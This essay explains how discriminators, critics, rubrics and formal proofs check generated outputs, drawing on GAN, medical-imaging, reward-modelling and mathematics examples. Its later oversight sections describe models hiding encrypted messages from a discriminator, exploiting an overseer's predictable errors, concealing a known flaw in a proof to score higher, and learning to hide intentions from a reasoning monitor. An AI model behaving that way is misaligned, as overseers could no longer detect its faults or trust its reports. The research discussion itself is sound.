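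They also trained a discriminator to distinguish the reasoning of Google's Gemini from that of DeepSeek-R1 purely by style, and used it to train a model that had never seen Gemini's reasoning. Ten people familiar with both styles then compared excerpts of the model's reasoning with Gemini's. They could tell which was which 82.3% of the time before the training and 55.9% after it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison didn't test whether the model's reasoning had become any sounder.

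## What does a high score say about a single output?

A high score is much better evidence that an output is plausible, either in general or for its particular input, than that it is correct. Reasoning that people can't distinguish from Gemini's may still be wrong.

Suppose a photograph shows a man walking behind a parked car that hides his legs. Any natural skeleton is plausible in general, including a seated one. A skeleton is plausible for this photograph if its head and arms line up with the man's and its legs are in mid-stride. It is correct only if its legs are where the man's legs were. The photograph doesn't show which leg was in front, so a skeleton with the wrong leg forward can still fit it.

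A discriminator that receives only the output y has the ideal score p(y)/(p(y) + q(y)), which concerns plausibility in general. If it also receives the input x, the ideal score becomes

p(y|x) / (p(y|x) + q(y|x))

where p(y|x) and q(y|x) are the frequencies of y among the reference outputs and the generated outputs for that input. If the left leg is forward in half of all such photographs, and the generator guesses "left" half the time, then every guess scores one half, whether it is right or wrong. Training a discriminator on inputs also requires matched pairs of inputs and reference outputs. Those pairs are often the labels that people hoped to do without.

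### Tumours added and removed

Medical imaging shows how harmful it can be to confuse plausibility with correctness. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained models to convert brain MRI scans from one type, Flair, to another, T1-weighted. Such a conversion should change the look of the scan but not the anatomy it shows.

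One of the methods, CycleGAN, learns from unmatched collections of the two scan types. A discriminator compares the converted scans with real T1 scans. A second network converts each scan back, and the loss penalises any difference from the original, which is meant to preserve the content. Cohen and colleagues, in what they call a caricature, trained one CycleGAN with only healthy T1 scans as reference examples and another with only T1 scans that contained tumours. The first erased tumours from patients' scans, and the second added tumours to healthy brains.

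The main experiment varied the proportion of tumours more gradually. It used 1,700 slices from a synthetic MRI dataset, half of them with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. Cohen and colleagues trained CycleGANs with 11 proportions of tumours among the T1 scans, from 0% to 100%, while the Flair scans stayed half and half. They used a small image classifier with 80% accuracy in place of a doctor. The classifier labelled more of the converted test scans as tumours as the proportion of tumours among the T1 training scans rose, even though the original test scans stayed the same.

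The formula for the ideal score predicts this. Suppose that 20% of the T1 scans contain tumours and that the generator faithfully converts the Flair scans, so 50% of its outputs contain tumours. An ideal discriminator scores a converted scan with a tumour at 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and a healthy one at 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62. The generator can therefore raise its score by erasing real tumours. Converting the scan back doesn't prevent this, because the generator can leave hidden information elsewhere in the converted image that is enough to restore the tumour.

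Cohen and colleagues trained 22 more models on matched pairs, in which the proportion of tumours was the same for both types of scan. Half of these models used a discriminator that received both the original scan and the converted one. The classifier's results varied less, but the pixel error still changed with the proportion of tumours. An ideal discriminator of this kind wouldn't have this problem, because the right conversion of a given scan doesn't depend on how common tumours are. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the capacity a real discriminator devotes to a feature depends on how often the feature appears.

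The other half used no discriminator and minimised only the pixel error. They were the least biased, and their error was high only when the training scans included no tumours. A model trained only on scans with tumours could still convert healthy ones, probably because a scan with a tumour also contains plenty of healthy tissue.

The study is a poor guide to how often this would happen in a hospital, because the scans were synthetic, the classifier was mediocre and the imbalance was deliberate. However, the fault is in the training objective, so a more powerful network would match the wrong proportion more closely. Cohen and colleagues recommend that doctors not interpret converted scans directly, but they do not object to using such scans as extra training data for other models.

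### Can a discriminator learn correctness?

In principle, a discriminator that receives the input can learn to recognise correct answers. If every reference answer is correct, an ideal discriminator scores every wrong answer 0. In the bug-fixing experiment, about half of the starting model's fixes passed the tests. If all the human fixes pass, and the discriminator's score depends only on whether a fix passes, the ideal score is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, for a passing fix and 0 for a failing one. Used as a reward, these scores would be about as useful as the unit tests.

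RARO's critic nearly matched a verifier on Countdown, but other discriminators have fallen far short. Damani and colleagues, who normally combine a discriminator with a verifier, also trained models on the discriminator's reward alone. On bug fixing, the model learned to make small edits like a person's, but its accuracy did not improve. They explain that the demonstrations show small edits directly but correctness only implicitly, and that the discriminator would have acted as a verifier if correctness had been easy to learn.

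The discriminator alone also did little for accuracy on Countdown-Code, their version of Countdown.

| | RARO, Countdown | Discriminator alone, Countdown-Code | Discriminator alone, bug fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged at once | The expert's and the policy's | One | One |
| Written reasoning before the verdict | Yes | No | No |
| What checking requires | Simple arithmetic | Simple arithmetic | Working out what a program does |
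| Reference answers | GPT-5's, all correct | o4-mini's, 10% of them cheating | Human fixes |
| Effect on accuracy | 2.0% to 54.4% | Little change | No improvement |

Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, since both versions of Countdown need only simple arithmetic. But it does seem to affect how closely a good critic can match a verifier. RARO's critic fell further short of a verifier on DeepMath, where answers are harder to check, than on Countdown.

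On DeepMath, removing either the paired expert answer or the written reasoning eliminated most of the method's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. But a critic that judged single answers still raised accuracy by about seven points over the starting model, so a paired answer isn't strictly necessary.

For Countdown, written reasoning seems the more likely explanation. A critic that writes can work out an expression and check whether it equals 24. Damani and colleagues' discriminator, a language model with an extra output for the score, has to give its score without any written working. It would have to learn arithmetic from labels that record only where each answer came from. RARO's critic was also prompted to look for the correct answer. Still, the two projects differ in model size, reference answers and output format, and nobody seems to have run either experiment with the other's discriminator.

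### Why high probability is the wrong test

It is hard to define what makes a single output plausible, even if we ignore correctness. A discriminator's score depends on what else the generator produces, so the same striding skeleton can score 0.4 or 0.67 with different numbers of other striding skeletons in the generator's output. An alternative is to build a good model of the reference examples and calculate the output's probability under that model.

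Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, uses a coin slightly biased towards heads to show why this fails. The most probable sequence of tosses is all heads, yet anyone who saw a simulator print it would suspect a bug. If the chance of heads is 0.51 and there are 100 tosses, the all-heads sequence is about seven times as probable as any particular sequence with 51 heads. Sequences with 51 heads look normal because there are about 10²⁹ of them.

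Counting the heads would catch this bug, but it would miss a simulator that strictly alternates heads and tails. One could add tests for alternation and other patterns. But every sequence has some feature that no other sequence has, so a long enough list of tests would reject every sequence.

Another idea is to require a typical probability instead of a high one. This doesn't help with a fair coin, because every sequence of a given length is equally probable and therefore typical. For images, Theis considers a model in which realistic examples look like random noise. Adjusting an image until its probability is typical would change only its contrast, so it would still show the original picture rather than noise.

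According to Theis, these tests measure how probable the output is if it came from the reference distribution, when they should measure how probable it is that the output came from that distribution. Estimating that second probability requires some account of where else the output might have come from.

A divergence, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the original GAN, compares two whole collections of outputs. Calculating one requires the generator's output frequencies or many samples from it, so you can't do it with a single image from an unknown source. A divergence of zero would guarantee that every output was as realistic as the reference examples, but a large divergence doesn't show that any particular output is bad, since it may only reflect a lack of variety among good ones.

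### Scoring one output against every alternative

Theis's solution is to compare the reference distribution P with every alternative that a computer program could describe, giving simpler alternatives more weight. The resulting score is

U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x)

where K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. Mathematicians call U the randomness deficiency, and Theis calls it a universal critic. A high value means that the output is unrealistic, the reverse of a discriminator's score.

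Every sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the first term is always 100. A program that prints 100 heads might take 20 bits, which gives that sequence a score of 80. For a typical sequence, the shortest program has to spell out every toss, which takes about 100 bits, so the score is near zero.

These scores have a definite meaning for a single output. Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025), in *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism*, define a critic δ as any score that satisfies

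sum over x of P(x) × 2^δ(x) ≤ 1

and U satisfies this condition. If a share s of genuine outputs scored t or more, those outputs alone would contribute at least s × 2^t to the sum, so s can be at most 2⁻ᵗ. Fewer than one genuine output in a thousand can score 10 or more, and a score of 80 is practically impossible. An ordinary discriminator's score provides no such guarantee.

The critic is universal because it doesn't depend on the generator, so it needs no adversarial training. Its score is at least as high as that of any computable test that compares P with one specific alternative, minus a deduction for the number of bits needed to describe that alternative. The deduction is small for simple faults, such as a completely black image. It is large for a generator that has memorised a training set, since describing that generator means describing every image in the set. The universal critic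 therefore accepts a memorised image as realistic. Theis considers this correct, because nobody could tell from the image alone that it was generated.

Judging several outputs together reduces the deduction per output. Suppose a generator always returns the same realistic photograph, which takes a million bits to describe. One copy scores about zero. Two copies together should take two million bits under P, but a program can store the photograph once and print it twice, so their joint score is about a million. The critic has in effect detected the repetition, as packing and the birthday test do.

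No program can calculate K(x) in general, so the universal critic can only be approximated. Theis gives an encouraging example from Serrà and colleagues, who studied why models trained on one set of images gave higher probability to images from another set. When they replaced K(x) with the size of the image after lossless compression, such as PNG, the problem nearly disappeared. But their test was about detecting unusual images, and Theis leaves open whether such a score could withstand a generator trained against it.

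Theis finds some support in a method that uses an image model to create three-dimensional scenes from text. The method works best when it strongly favours images that are more probable given the text than in general. Theis reads this as a rough comparison between the desired source and a mixture of alternatives. The scenes were blurry without the comparison and still tend to be oversaturated with it, so the approximation still has faults that show up under optimisation.

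### Realism without the right answer

Research on image compression has taken up these ideas because a decompressed image should look natural as well as resemble the original. Theorists had usually expressed naturalness as a divergence between decompressed images and natural ones. Hamdi and colleagues (2025) object that people can't perceive many of the differences a divergence measures. For example, nobody could distinguish natural images in general from random draws from a very large fixed set of them.

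They instead require each decompressed signal to satisfy a universal critic. This is a demanding test of a single output because a critic can check any computable property that nearly all genuine signals share. For example, the longest run of heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin is usually about 10. When people invent "random" sequences, the runs are too short, and a critic that measures runs would detect this.

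Yet the requirement is very easy to meet. Under a strict divergence, the best compression requires the sender and receiver to share a supply of random numbers, even if each can also generate its own. Hamdi and colleagues prove that a universal critic makes this shared randomness unnecessary unless the batches it examines grow exponentially with the length of the signal, at a high enough rate. If the critic judges one output at a time, a system with no randomness at all is good enough, although it can produce only one output for each possible message. Similarly, the limited-support theorem shows that discriminators of limited size can accept a generator that produces only a fraction of the real variety. Hamdi and colleagues' theorem assumes that the symbols in a signal are independent, which is not true of the pixels in a photograph.

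Hamdi and Gündüz (2026) point out in *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* that a receiver can achieve perfect realism without any message by drawing a high-quality image at random from a database. The image would satisfy any test of realism but be unrelated to the original. Compression systems avoid this by also limiting the distortion, the difference between the original and the decompressed image.

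Hamdi and Gündüz's overview compares this problem with coordination, in which, for example, two drones must choose compatible flight paths. In coordination, the target is the joint distribution of both paths, so each path has to be plausible given the other. This corresponds to a discriminator that receives the input as well as the output. Hamdi and Gündüz propose extending universal critics to this case, which they describe as a source of new open problems. A test for correct proofs would face a further difficulty, because P would have to be a distribution of correct proofs, and anyone who could specify that distribution would have little need for the critic.

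### Rejecting outputs to restore the right mix

A discriminator's score can still be useful as a filter if people use it for what it measures. If D is ideal, then D = p/(p + q) and 1 − D = q/(p + q), so

D/(1 − D) = p/q

This gives the ratio of real to generated frequency for any output, as *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) notes. *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (2018) uses the ratio to correct how often each output appears. Its filter keeps each output with a probability equal to the output's ratio divided by the largest ratio, M. The table uses the same real pose frequencies as before, but a new generator that produces too many striding skeletons.

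| Pose | Real frequency, p | Generated frequency, q | D | D/(1 − D) | Chance of keeping | Share of all outputs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striding | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| Standing | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 2 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Crouching | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 2 | 1 | 0.05 |

The filter keeps half of all outputs. Of those, 60% are striding, 30% standing and 10% crouching, which matches the real mix. With an ideal discriminator, the filter always recovers the real mix. If an output has frequency q and the filter keeps it with probability p/(qM), the kept copies make up p/M of all outputs. Dividing by the total share kept, 1/M, gives p, the output's real frequency.

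The filter discards five out of eight striding skeletons at random, regardless of their individual quality, and there may be nothing wrong with any of them. A filter that instead kept only outputs scoring above one half would discard every striding skeleton, even though striding is the most common real pose.

*Discriminator Rejection Sampling* found that images with a high chance of acceptance looked better, with more coherent and recognisable objects. This makes sense if the generator often produces malformed objects that real photographs never contain. The method recovers the real distribution exactly only under strict assumptions, and *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes how it works without them. The discriminator is first trained further on real images held back from the original training and an equal number of generated ones. The method then assumes the discriminator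 is ideal and sets M to the largest ratio found so far.

A single rare output can make this wasteful. If the generator produced crouching skeletons only 0.1% of the time, their ratio would be 100 and the filter would keep 1% of all outputs. Ratios this large are common for complicated outputs such as images. The method therefore includes a setting that raises the acceptance rate, but the result then no longer matches the real mix exactly (*Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*, 2023). According to *Latent reweighting, an almost free improvement for GANs* (2021), some related algorithms let the user choose the acceptance rate, but they too only approximate the target. None of these filters can supply a pose that the generator never produces. *Collaborative Sampling* avoids this limit by using the discriminator's slope to modify outputs instead of rejecting them.

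A discriminator reused from adversarial training can also be useless for finding mistakes. If training succeeds completely, D is one half for every output, every ratio is 1, and the filter keeps everything. That's harmless if the aim is to restore the right mix, because the mix is already right, but individual outputs can still be wrong. For example, if a generator produces a perfect mix of skeletons but attaches a tenth of them to the wrong photographs, a discriminator that receives only skeletons would still give every one a score of one half.

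### Choosing the best of several answers

RARO's critic can also choose among the policy's finished answers. In a test on DeepMath, the policy wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the critic ran a knockout tournament, comparing answers in pairs until one remained after 15 comparisons. This raised the smallest model from about 41% to 53.6%, the gain mentioned earlier. *Escaping the Verifier* reports that the model with 3 billion parameters went from 49.1% to 57.9%.

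The gain from the tournament is the best evidence that the critic had learned something about correctness. In training it compared an expert's answer with the policy's, so it could succeed by recognising the expert's style. It could not do that in the tournament, where both answers came from the policy. Taking the most common final answer among the 16 might achieve some of the same gain with less computation. A champion that has beaten four opponents is still wrong 46% of the time, and the tournament produces a champion even when all 16 answers are wrong.

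Selection works less well if the discriminator has mainly learned to recognise an author, which may be why Wiliński and colleagues' filter did only slightly better than random choice. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) had already identified this problem in *Inverse-RLignment*. Reference answers written by a stronger model or a person differ from the policy's answers in many small ways, such as favourite verbs and formatting. A discriminator can use these habits to separate the two sets while learning little about quality.

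To fix this, they leave the reference answers out of the discriminator's training. They first fine-tune the model on the reference answers, then train the discriminator to distinguish the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. The two models are nearly the same, so more of the difference between their answers should come from what the model learned in fine-tuning. They then use the discriminator to pick the best of N answers from the fine-tuned model, assuming that going further in the same direction is an improvement.

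Sun and van der Schaar tested this by training GPT-2 to give harmless answers and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to give helpful ones, with reference answers written by GPT-4. This discriminator did better than the two they had trained directly on reference answers, as scored by publicly available reward models. They then used GPT-4 to compare the discriminator's choices with single answers from the fine-tuned model and with the choices of a preference-trained reward model.

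| Task | Compared with | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Fine-tuned model | 67.7 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Harmless | Preference-trained selection | 42.2 | 35.1 | 22.7 |
| Helpful | Fine-tuned model | 93.2 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Helpful | Preference-trained selection | 31.8 | 29.8 | 38.3 |

The discriminator roughly matched a reward model that needed human preference data, which is impressive for a method that uses none. However, GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and judged the winners, so a bias towards its own style may have raised the figures. The models were also small and are now old. Both tasks are matters of judgement, so the results don't show whether the chosen answers were more often true.

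### Base rates and selection

How much confidence a passing score deserves also depends on how often the generator is right to begin with. Suppose a filter passes 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If a share s of all answers is correct, the share correct among those that pass is

0.95 × s / (0.95 × s + 0.10 × (1 − s))

When half of all answers are correct, 90% of the answers that pass the filter are correct. When only 1% of all answers are correct, that figure falls to 9%, even though the filter is equally accurate. Unfortunately, people most want a filter for difficult tasks, where correct answers are rare.

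These figures assume that the generator submits one answer to each question. Suppose instead that it can try each question up to 16 times and submits the first answer that passes the filter. For simplicity, assume that it always gets some questions right and always gets the rest wrong, and that the filter's mistakes on different attempts are independent. For each question the generator gets wrong, the probability that at least one answer passes is then 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%.

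| Questions the generator can answer | Correct among passing answers, one attempt | Correct among passing answers, up to 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 55% |
| 10% | 51% | 12% |
| 1% | 9% | 1% |

With 16 attempts, passing the filter is hardly any evidence that an answer is correct. The filter still passes 10% of individual wrong answers, as measured, but the answers that reach the user are no longer a random sample. However, a filter that rejects one wrong answer to a question will often reject similar ones, so repeated attempts may do less damage than this suggests.

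Training against the filter can be worse, because the generator learns which wrong answers pass and produces more of them. The 10% error rate then no longer holds even for individual answers. If nearly all the wrong answers eventually pass, the share of passing answers that are correct falls back to about what it was without the filter. Theis makes the same point about measures of realism, whose weaknesses often appear only when someone optimises against them. A training objective has to penalise every unrealistic output that optimisation might reach, while a detector only has to catch a limited set of known faults.

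Error rates measured on ordinary outputs therefore don't predict the error rate among selected outputs. Finding that rate requires checking a sample of the selected outputs by other means, and repeating the check whenever the generator changes or gets more attempts.

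## Can discriminators check outputs that no human example matches?

AI systems now produce some work faster than experts can check it. Research-level proofs are an example, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. A discriminator might reduce the experts' load, because it needs examples of good work but no definition of it. The argument goes like this:

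1. People can supply good examples of the work.
2. A discriminator trained on those examples learns what makes them good.
3. The discriminator keeps pace as the generator improves.
4. Passing the discriminator is therefore evidence that an output is good.

For most kinds of work, people can supply the examples a discriminator learns from. Journals, for instance, contain many proofs, most of them presumably sound. But help is needed most on open problems, which have no published correct solutions, so a discriminator for such solutions has to learn from problems that people have already solved.

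### Outputs better than the examples

A discriminator's training labels record who made each output, not how good it is. This matters little while people's work is clearly better than the generator's, but it matters a great deal once the generator can do things people can't. Suppose mathematicians and a generator write three kinds of proof in these proportions:

| Proof | Share of human proofs, p | Share of generated proofs, q | Ideal score, p/(p + q) |
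|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method, correct | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Familiar method, wrong | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| New method, correct | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The ideal discriminator scores a wrong proof by a familiar method higher than a correct proof of a kind no person has written. Adding a verifier, as VARL does, doesn't fix this. VARL multiplies the verifier's reward by the discriminator's, so a new kind of proof would get zero reward even if it passed the verifier.

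A real discriminator wouldn't give exactly zero. No two proofs are identical, so it has to generalise from features such as length, notation and layout. It might give the new proof a decent score because the notation is ordinary, which is better than zero but has nothing to do with the mathematics.

One approach is to use a feature map, so that the discriminator judges only selected features of an output. If the map keeps only the completeness of the citations and whether the author defines each symbol before using it, a proof by a new method can score as well as any other. However, the score then measures only those two features, and a map that could extract correctness would already be a verifier.

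Another response is to use the score only as a veto, rejecting outputs that look very unlike human work and ignoring smaller differences. With a cut-off of 0.1, a veto in this example would reject every correct proof by a new method and pass every wrong one. A veto makes more sense for oddities that would be faults in any proof, such as a paragraph that repeats itself or a citation to a paper that doesn't exist. Simple rules could probably catch many of these too.

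### Meeting halfway

People can also change the examples. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, an essay on the website Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that a person do the task in a way an AI system can imitate, even if the person would normally do it differently.

The proposal adds a twist to the adversarial game. Christiano names the players Hugh (a person), Arthur (the generator) and Eva (the discriminator). In each round:

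1. Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task.
2. Eva guesses which output came from whom.
3. Arthur learns to produce outputs that Eva attributes to Hugh.
4. Hugh learns to produce outputs that Eva attributes to Arthur, but he must always complete the task.

Here the reference examples change to become more like the generator's outputs, whereas in the 2014 game they are fixed. Suppose Hugh proves 90% of his theorems with a short conceptual argument and 10% by checking a long list of cases, and Arthur can only check cases. An ideal discriminator gives Arthur's proofs a score of 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. If Hugh switches entirely to checking cases, Arthur's proofs score 0.5.

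Christiano describes what Arthur can learn this way as the "intersection" of the two players' abilities, which can be smaller than either player's own. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection includes no way to move. More exactly, training fails if Eva can learn to divide the successful methods into two groups, where Hugh can't learn any method in one group and Arthur can't learn any in the other.

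So the method alone doesn't enable Arthur to do more than Hugh can. Christiano relies on a separate bootstrapping process for that, and he is unsure how often it would work. He says Hugh may need a lot of help from AI assistants to produce his examples. With that help, a mathematician might write proofs that no unaided person could, which would supply some of the missing examples. But the mathematician would have to check whatever the assistants contributed.

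A bigger problem is that Christiano assumes Eva can learn to tell success from failure, which is the premise in doubt. His proposal may still make that more likely. When Hugh copies Arthur's methods and style, Eva can no longer use them to tell who made an output, and whether the output succeeds becomes one of the few differences left for her to learn. This seems to be the best argument for meeting halfway, and it applies to any discriminator that relies on style.

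The procedure takes a lot of human work, so Christiano would use it only occasionally once the system is running. Arthur usually acts without a check, but sometimes the system pauses before an action, and Hugh chooses his own action without seeing Arthur's. Eva then receives both actions and guesses which one is Arthur's. If Eva is right, Eva gets 1 and Arthur gets −1. If Eva is wrong, the scores are reversed. Arthur chooses every action as if it will be checked this way.

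Christiano finds this reassuring because Arthur is trained only to win a guessing game, never to bring about anything in the outside world. People could also use the veto again, rejecting any action that Eva rates as probably Arthur's. A contributor to the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* objects that the scheme seems to get "the worst of both worlds", or at least does no better than imitation. The objection fairly describes the limit of what the scheme can achieve. However, as Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* points out, researchers already adapt to their systems without planning to, because they concentrate on tasks that available systems can do using methods those systems can imitate.

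### Fixed good examples, ever subtler bad ones

Christiano also notes that Eva and Arthur have to stay roughly evenly matched. A proposal called Oversight Leagues relies on the contest between the two sides to keep them matched. An agent trains to satisfy an evaluator. The evaluator trains on a fixed set of good examples, which people supply at the start, and a growing set of bad ones, which the agent supplies. For proofs, the bad examples might be gibberish at first, then proofs with missing steps, then proofs with a single false lemma. The evaluator has to draw finer and finer distinctions, which are meant to bring its judgments closer to what people want.

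Critics of the idea reply that it trains a very capable agent to pursue whatever the evaluator can easily measure. For example, a website can measure what makes people click "like" much more easily than what they care about. The good examples also don't show which standard the evaluator should learn. A set of sound, well-written proofs fits both "correct" and "convincing to an expert". Only a false proof that convinces experts would distinguish the two standards, and such a proof may well convince the evaluator too.

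Training also labels everything the agent produces as a bad example, including its successes. As the agent becomes more useful, more of these labels are wrong. Once half of its proofs are correct, half of the evaluator's "bad" examples are good ones, and training pushes the evaluator to reject them.

The evidence from GANs is mixed. Their outputs have come much closer than random noise to distributions that nobody could define, such as photographs of faces, which suggests that adversarial training can teach a model a standard that people can't state. But the outputs have often had visible flaws. It is also unclear how much adversarial training adds to simply modelling the good examples, and early adversarial text generators did no better than ordinary language models. An obvious improvement to the basic scheme would be for the evaluator to keep getting new good examples from people.

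### Information the discriminator lacks

A discriminator can fail to keep up with the model it checks even if it is the more capable of the two. Arbital's *Informed oversight* formalizes this problem with an overseer B that gives an agent A the reward B(y) for an action y, so that A will choose actions with a high true value U(y). This works if B(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning roughly that A can't predict its errors. If A can predict them, it can choose actions that B overrates. According to the entry, efficiency is hard to achieve even when B is smarter than A.

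Checking an action is difficult because A made it and may have information that the action doesn't reveal. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* gives the example of people who always produce photos of cat drawings. An imitator produces similar photos but hides messages in them that the discriminator can't detect. If the messages are well encrypted, they look like the random noise in any photograph, and even a much larger discriminator couldn't detect them without the key. CycleGAN, the method that converted brain scans, can hide information in its images in a similar way.

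The same could happen with a proof. Suppose a generator tests a lemma on many cases, finds one where the lemma fails, and leaves that case out of the written proof. A discriminator that receives only the written proof would have to rediscover the exception.

Showing the overseer the agent's reasoning as well as its action might help. *Informed oversight*, a LessWrong entry on the same problem, notes that the overseer would then have to understand something about how the agent thinks. Baker and colleagues also found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions.

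Christiano raised the possibility of adding a bonus for informative explanations to the overseer's evaluation of the agent. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, objects that this goes wrong when a good explanation would lower the evaluation. For example, a flawed proof might score 8 if the flaw goes unnoticed and 5 if the agent points it out. With a bonus of 2 for a full explanation, the agent would still score higher by hiding the flaw (8) than by revealing it (7). A bonus above 3 would fix this case, but nobody knows in advance how much revealing each hidden flaw would lower the evaluation.

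The entry on human-imitators also describes retrodiction, a method that doesn't use a discriminator. It scores a model by the probability the model gave to a person's actual answer, which avoids the hidden messages. But it needs a person's answer to score against, so it can't reward a better one.

### Noticing a flaw and naming it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how much a model can detect about its own mistakes and how much of that it can explain to a person. They fine-tuned five GPT-3-style language models, now mainly of historical interest, to summarise what a passage says about a given topic. They also trained the models to predict whether a summary had a flaw and to write critiques describing one.

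The flaw predictor is called a discriminator, but it learned from people's yes-or-no judgements of quality and didn't have to infer quality from authorship. Its results therefore probably overstate what an ordinary discriminator can detect.

To put the abilities on one scale, they had a model write two answers to the same question and choose between them in different ways:

| Ability | Answer chosen |
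|---|---|
| Generating (G) | Either one, at random |
| Discriminating (D) | The one less likely to be flawed, according to the model's own prediction |
| Critiquing (C) | The one whose critique was less serious, according to a person |

Suppose people compare the chosen answer with one of the original two, picked at random. Half the time the two are the same answer, which counts as half a win, so even a perfect choice wins only 75% of the time. A random choice, which is the baseline for generating, wins 50%. The "gaps" are the differences between the methods' win rates. If discriminating won 62% of the time and critiquing 57% (invented figures), the gap between generating and discriminating would be 12 points, and the gap between critiquing and discriminating would be 5 points.

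Choosing by prediction and choosing by critique both beat a random choice, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. On summaries, prediction beat critiques by about the same amount at every model size. Prediction also did better on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle. Critiques did better on adding six-digit numbers and on reading comprehension, where a program judged the answers and critiques in place of people. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into critiques.

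The predictor's lead on summaries is more surprising than it looks, because a person threw out the invalid critiques, while the predictor had no such help. But Saunders and colleagues suspect that the predictor may be using labellers' writing styles to identify those who tend to write worse summaries. Part of its lead may therefore come from the familiar shortcut of judging the author, which can apparently arise even when the labels are about quality.

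These measurements involved only two answers and no training against the predictor, so they don't show what would still hold if a generator were trained to beat it. RARO's knockout tournament on DeepMath is a newer example of a positive gap between generating and discriminating, but it didn't measure critiques separately.

A person can check a model's critique but not its score, though the score can draw on information the model can't put into words. In another experiment, Saunders and colleagues asked people to find flaws in summaries, with or without eight critiques from the model. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the person who wrote them had hidden on purpose. People found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without the critiques and 45% with them. The people who wrote those summaries judged about the same share of the reported flaws to be valid in both cases (73% and 71%), so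 the critiques didn't simply lead people to complain more. However, the task took people at most about ten minutes, and it isn't clear that the benefit extends to work they find really hard.

### 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, generated by a model it had not released. It withdrew three a day later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

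Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If each of the 372 problems has one main result, roughly 216 have no Lean proof, and OpenAI has warned that some of these could contain issues. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

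A discriminator trained to distinguish published papers from these manuscripts would first learn to recognise the model's writing, and might then give every manuscript a score near zero. Hiding the most obvious differences could make the scores more useful, because they might then show which manuscripts read least like papers. Mathematicians could use such a ranking, since even the list of abstracts runs to about 40 pages, which one mathematician called overwhelming in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

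But a manuscript that reads badly can still be correct. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. That is a reasonable judgement of plausibility for a busy person to make, and it doesn't conflict with Sutherland's expectation that most of the results will hold up.

A wrong sign may change a single character and leave the rest of a paper looking normal. The two dependent manuscripts would have been even harder to flag, because the error they relied on was in a different document, and a discriminator that scored one manuscript at a time would have had no access to it.

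Suppose, to use invented figures, that 90% of the results without a Lean proof are correct, and that a discriminator passes 95% of the correct ones and 90% of the wrong ones, because most mistakes hardly affect how a paper reads. Then 90.5% of the results that pass are correct, barely more than the 90% before the check. Suppose instead that people look for errors, find them at the rates Saunders and colleagues measured for summaries, and raise no false alarms. Among the results where they found no errors, 92.5% would be correct if they worked unaided and 94.2% if they had critiques. Proofs are much harder than summaries, so the real rates could be far lower, but a critique at least directs the reader to a particular line.

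A rubric can help with things mathematicians know to ask for. An advisory group on mathematics and AI had recommended that companies name the model, give its instructions and computing time, and provide formal proofs where possible. These recommendations work much like a rubric, and outsiders can see where a release falls short. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI left out the prompts and the computing time for individual problems. But a release could follow every recommendation and still contain the sign error. The group stressed that its involvement did not validate the results, as Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports.

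OpenAI also published very little of the model's reasoning. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* mentions abridged summaries for ten groups of results. For the other results, an outside overseer has only the finished text and sometimes a Lean proof, so any doubtful step the model detected and left out would be hard to recover.

Lean is by far the strongest of these checks, but it covers only what someone has translated into it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may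 have found two different proofs. A discriminator trained on papers alone couldn't have detected the mismatch. A critic that read both versions might have, as might a person using a rubric that included checking whether the two agree.

| Fault | Discriminator trained on papers | Critique | Rubric | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text unlike a published paper | Likely to detect it | Can describe it | If a criterion covers it | No |
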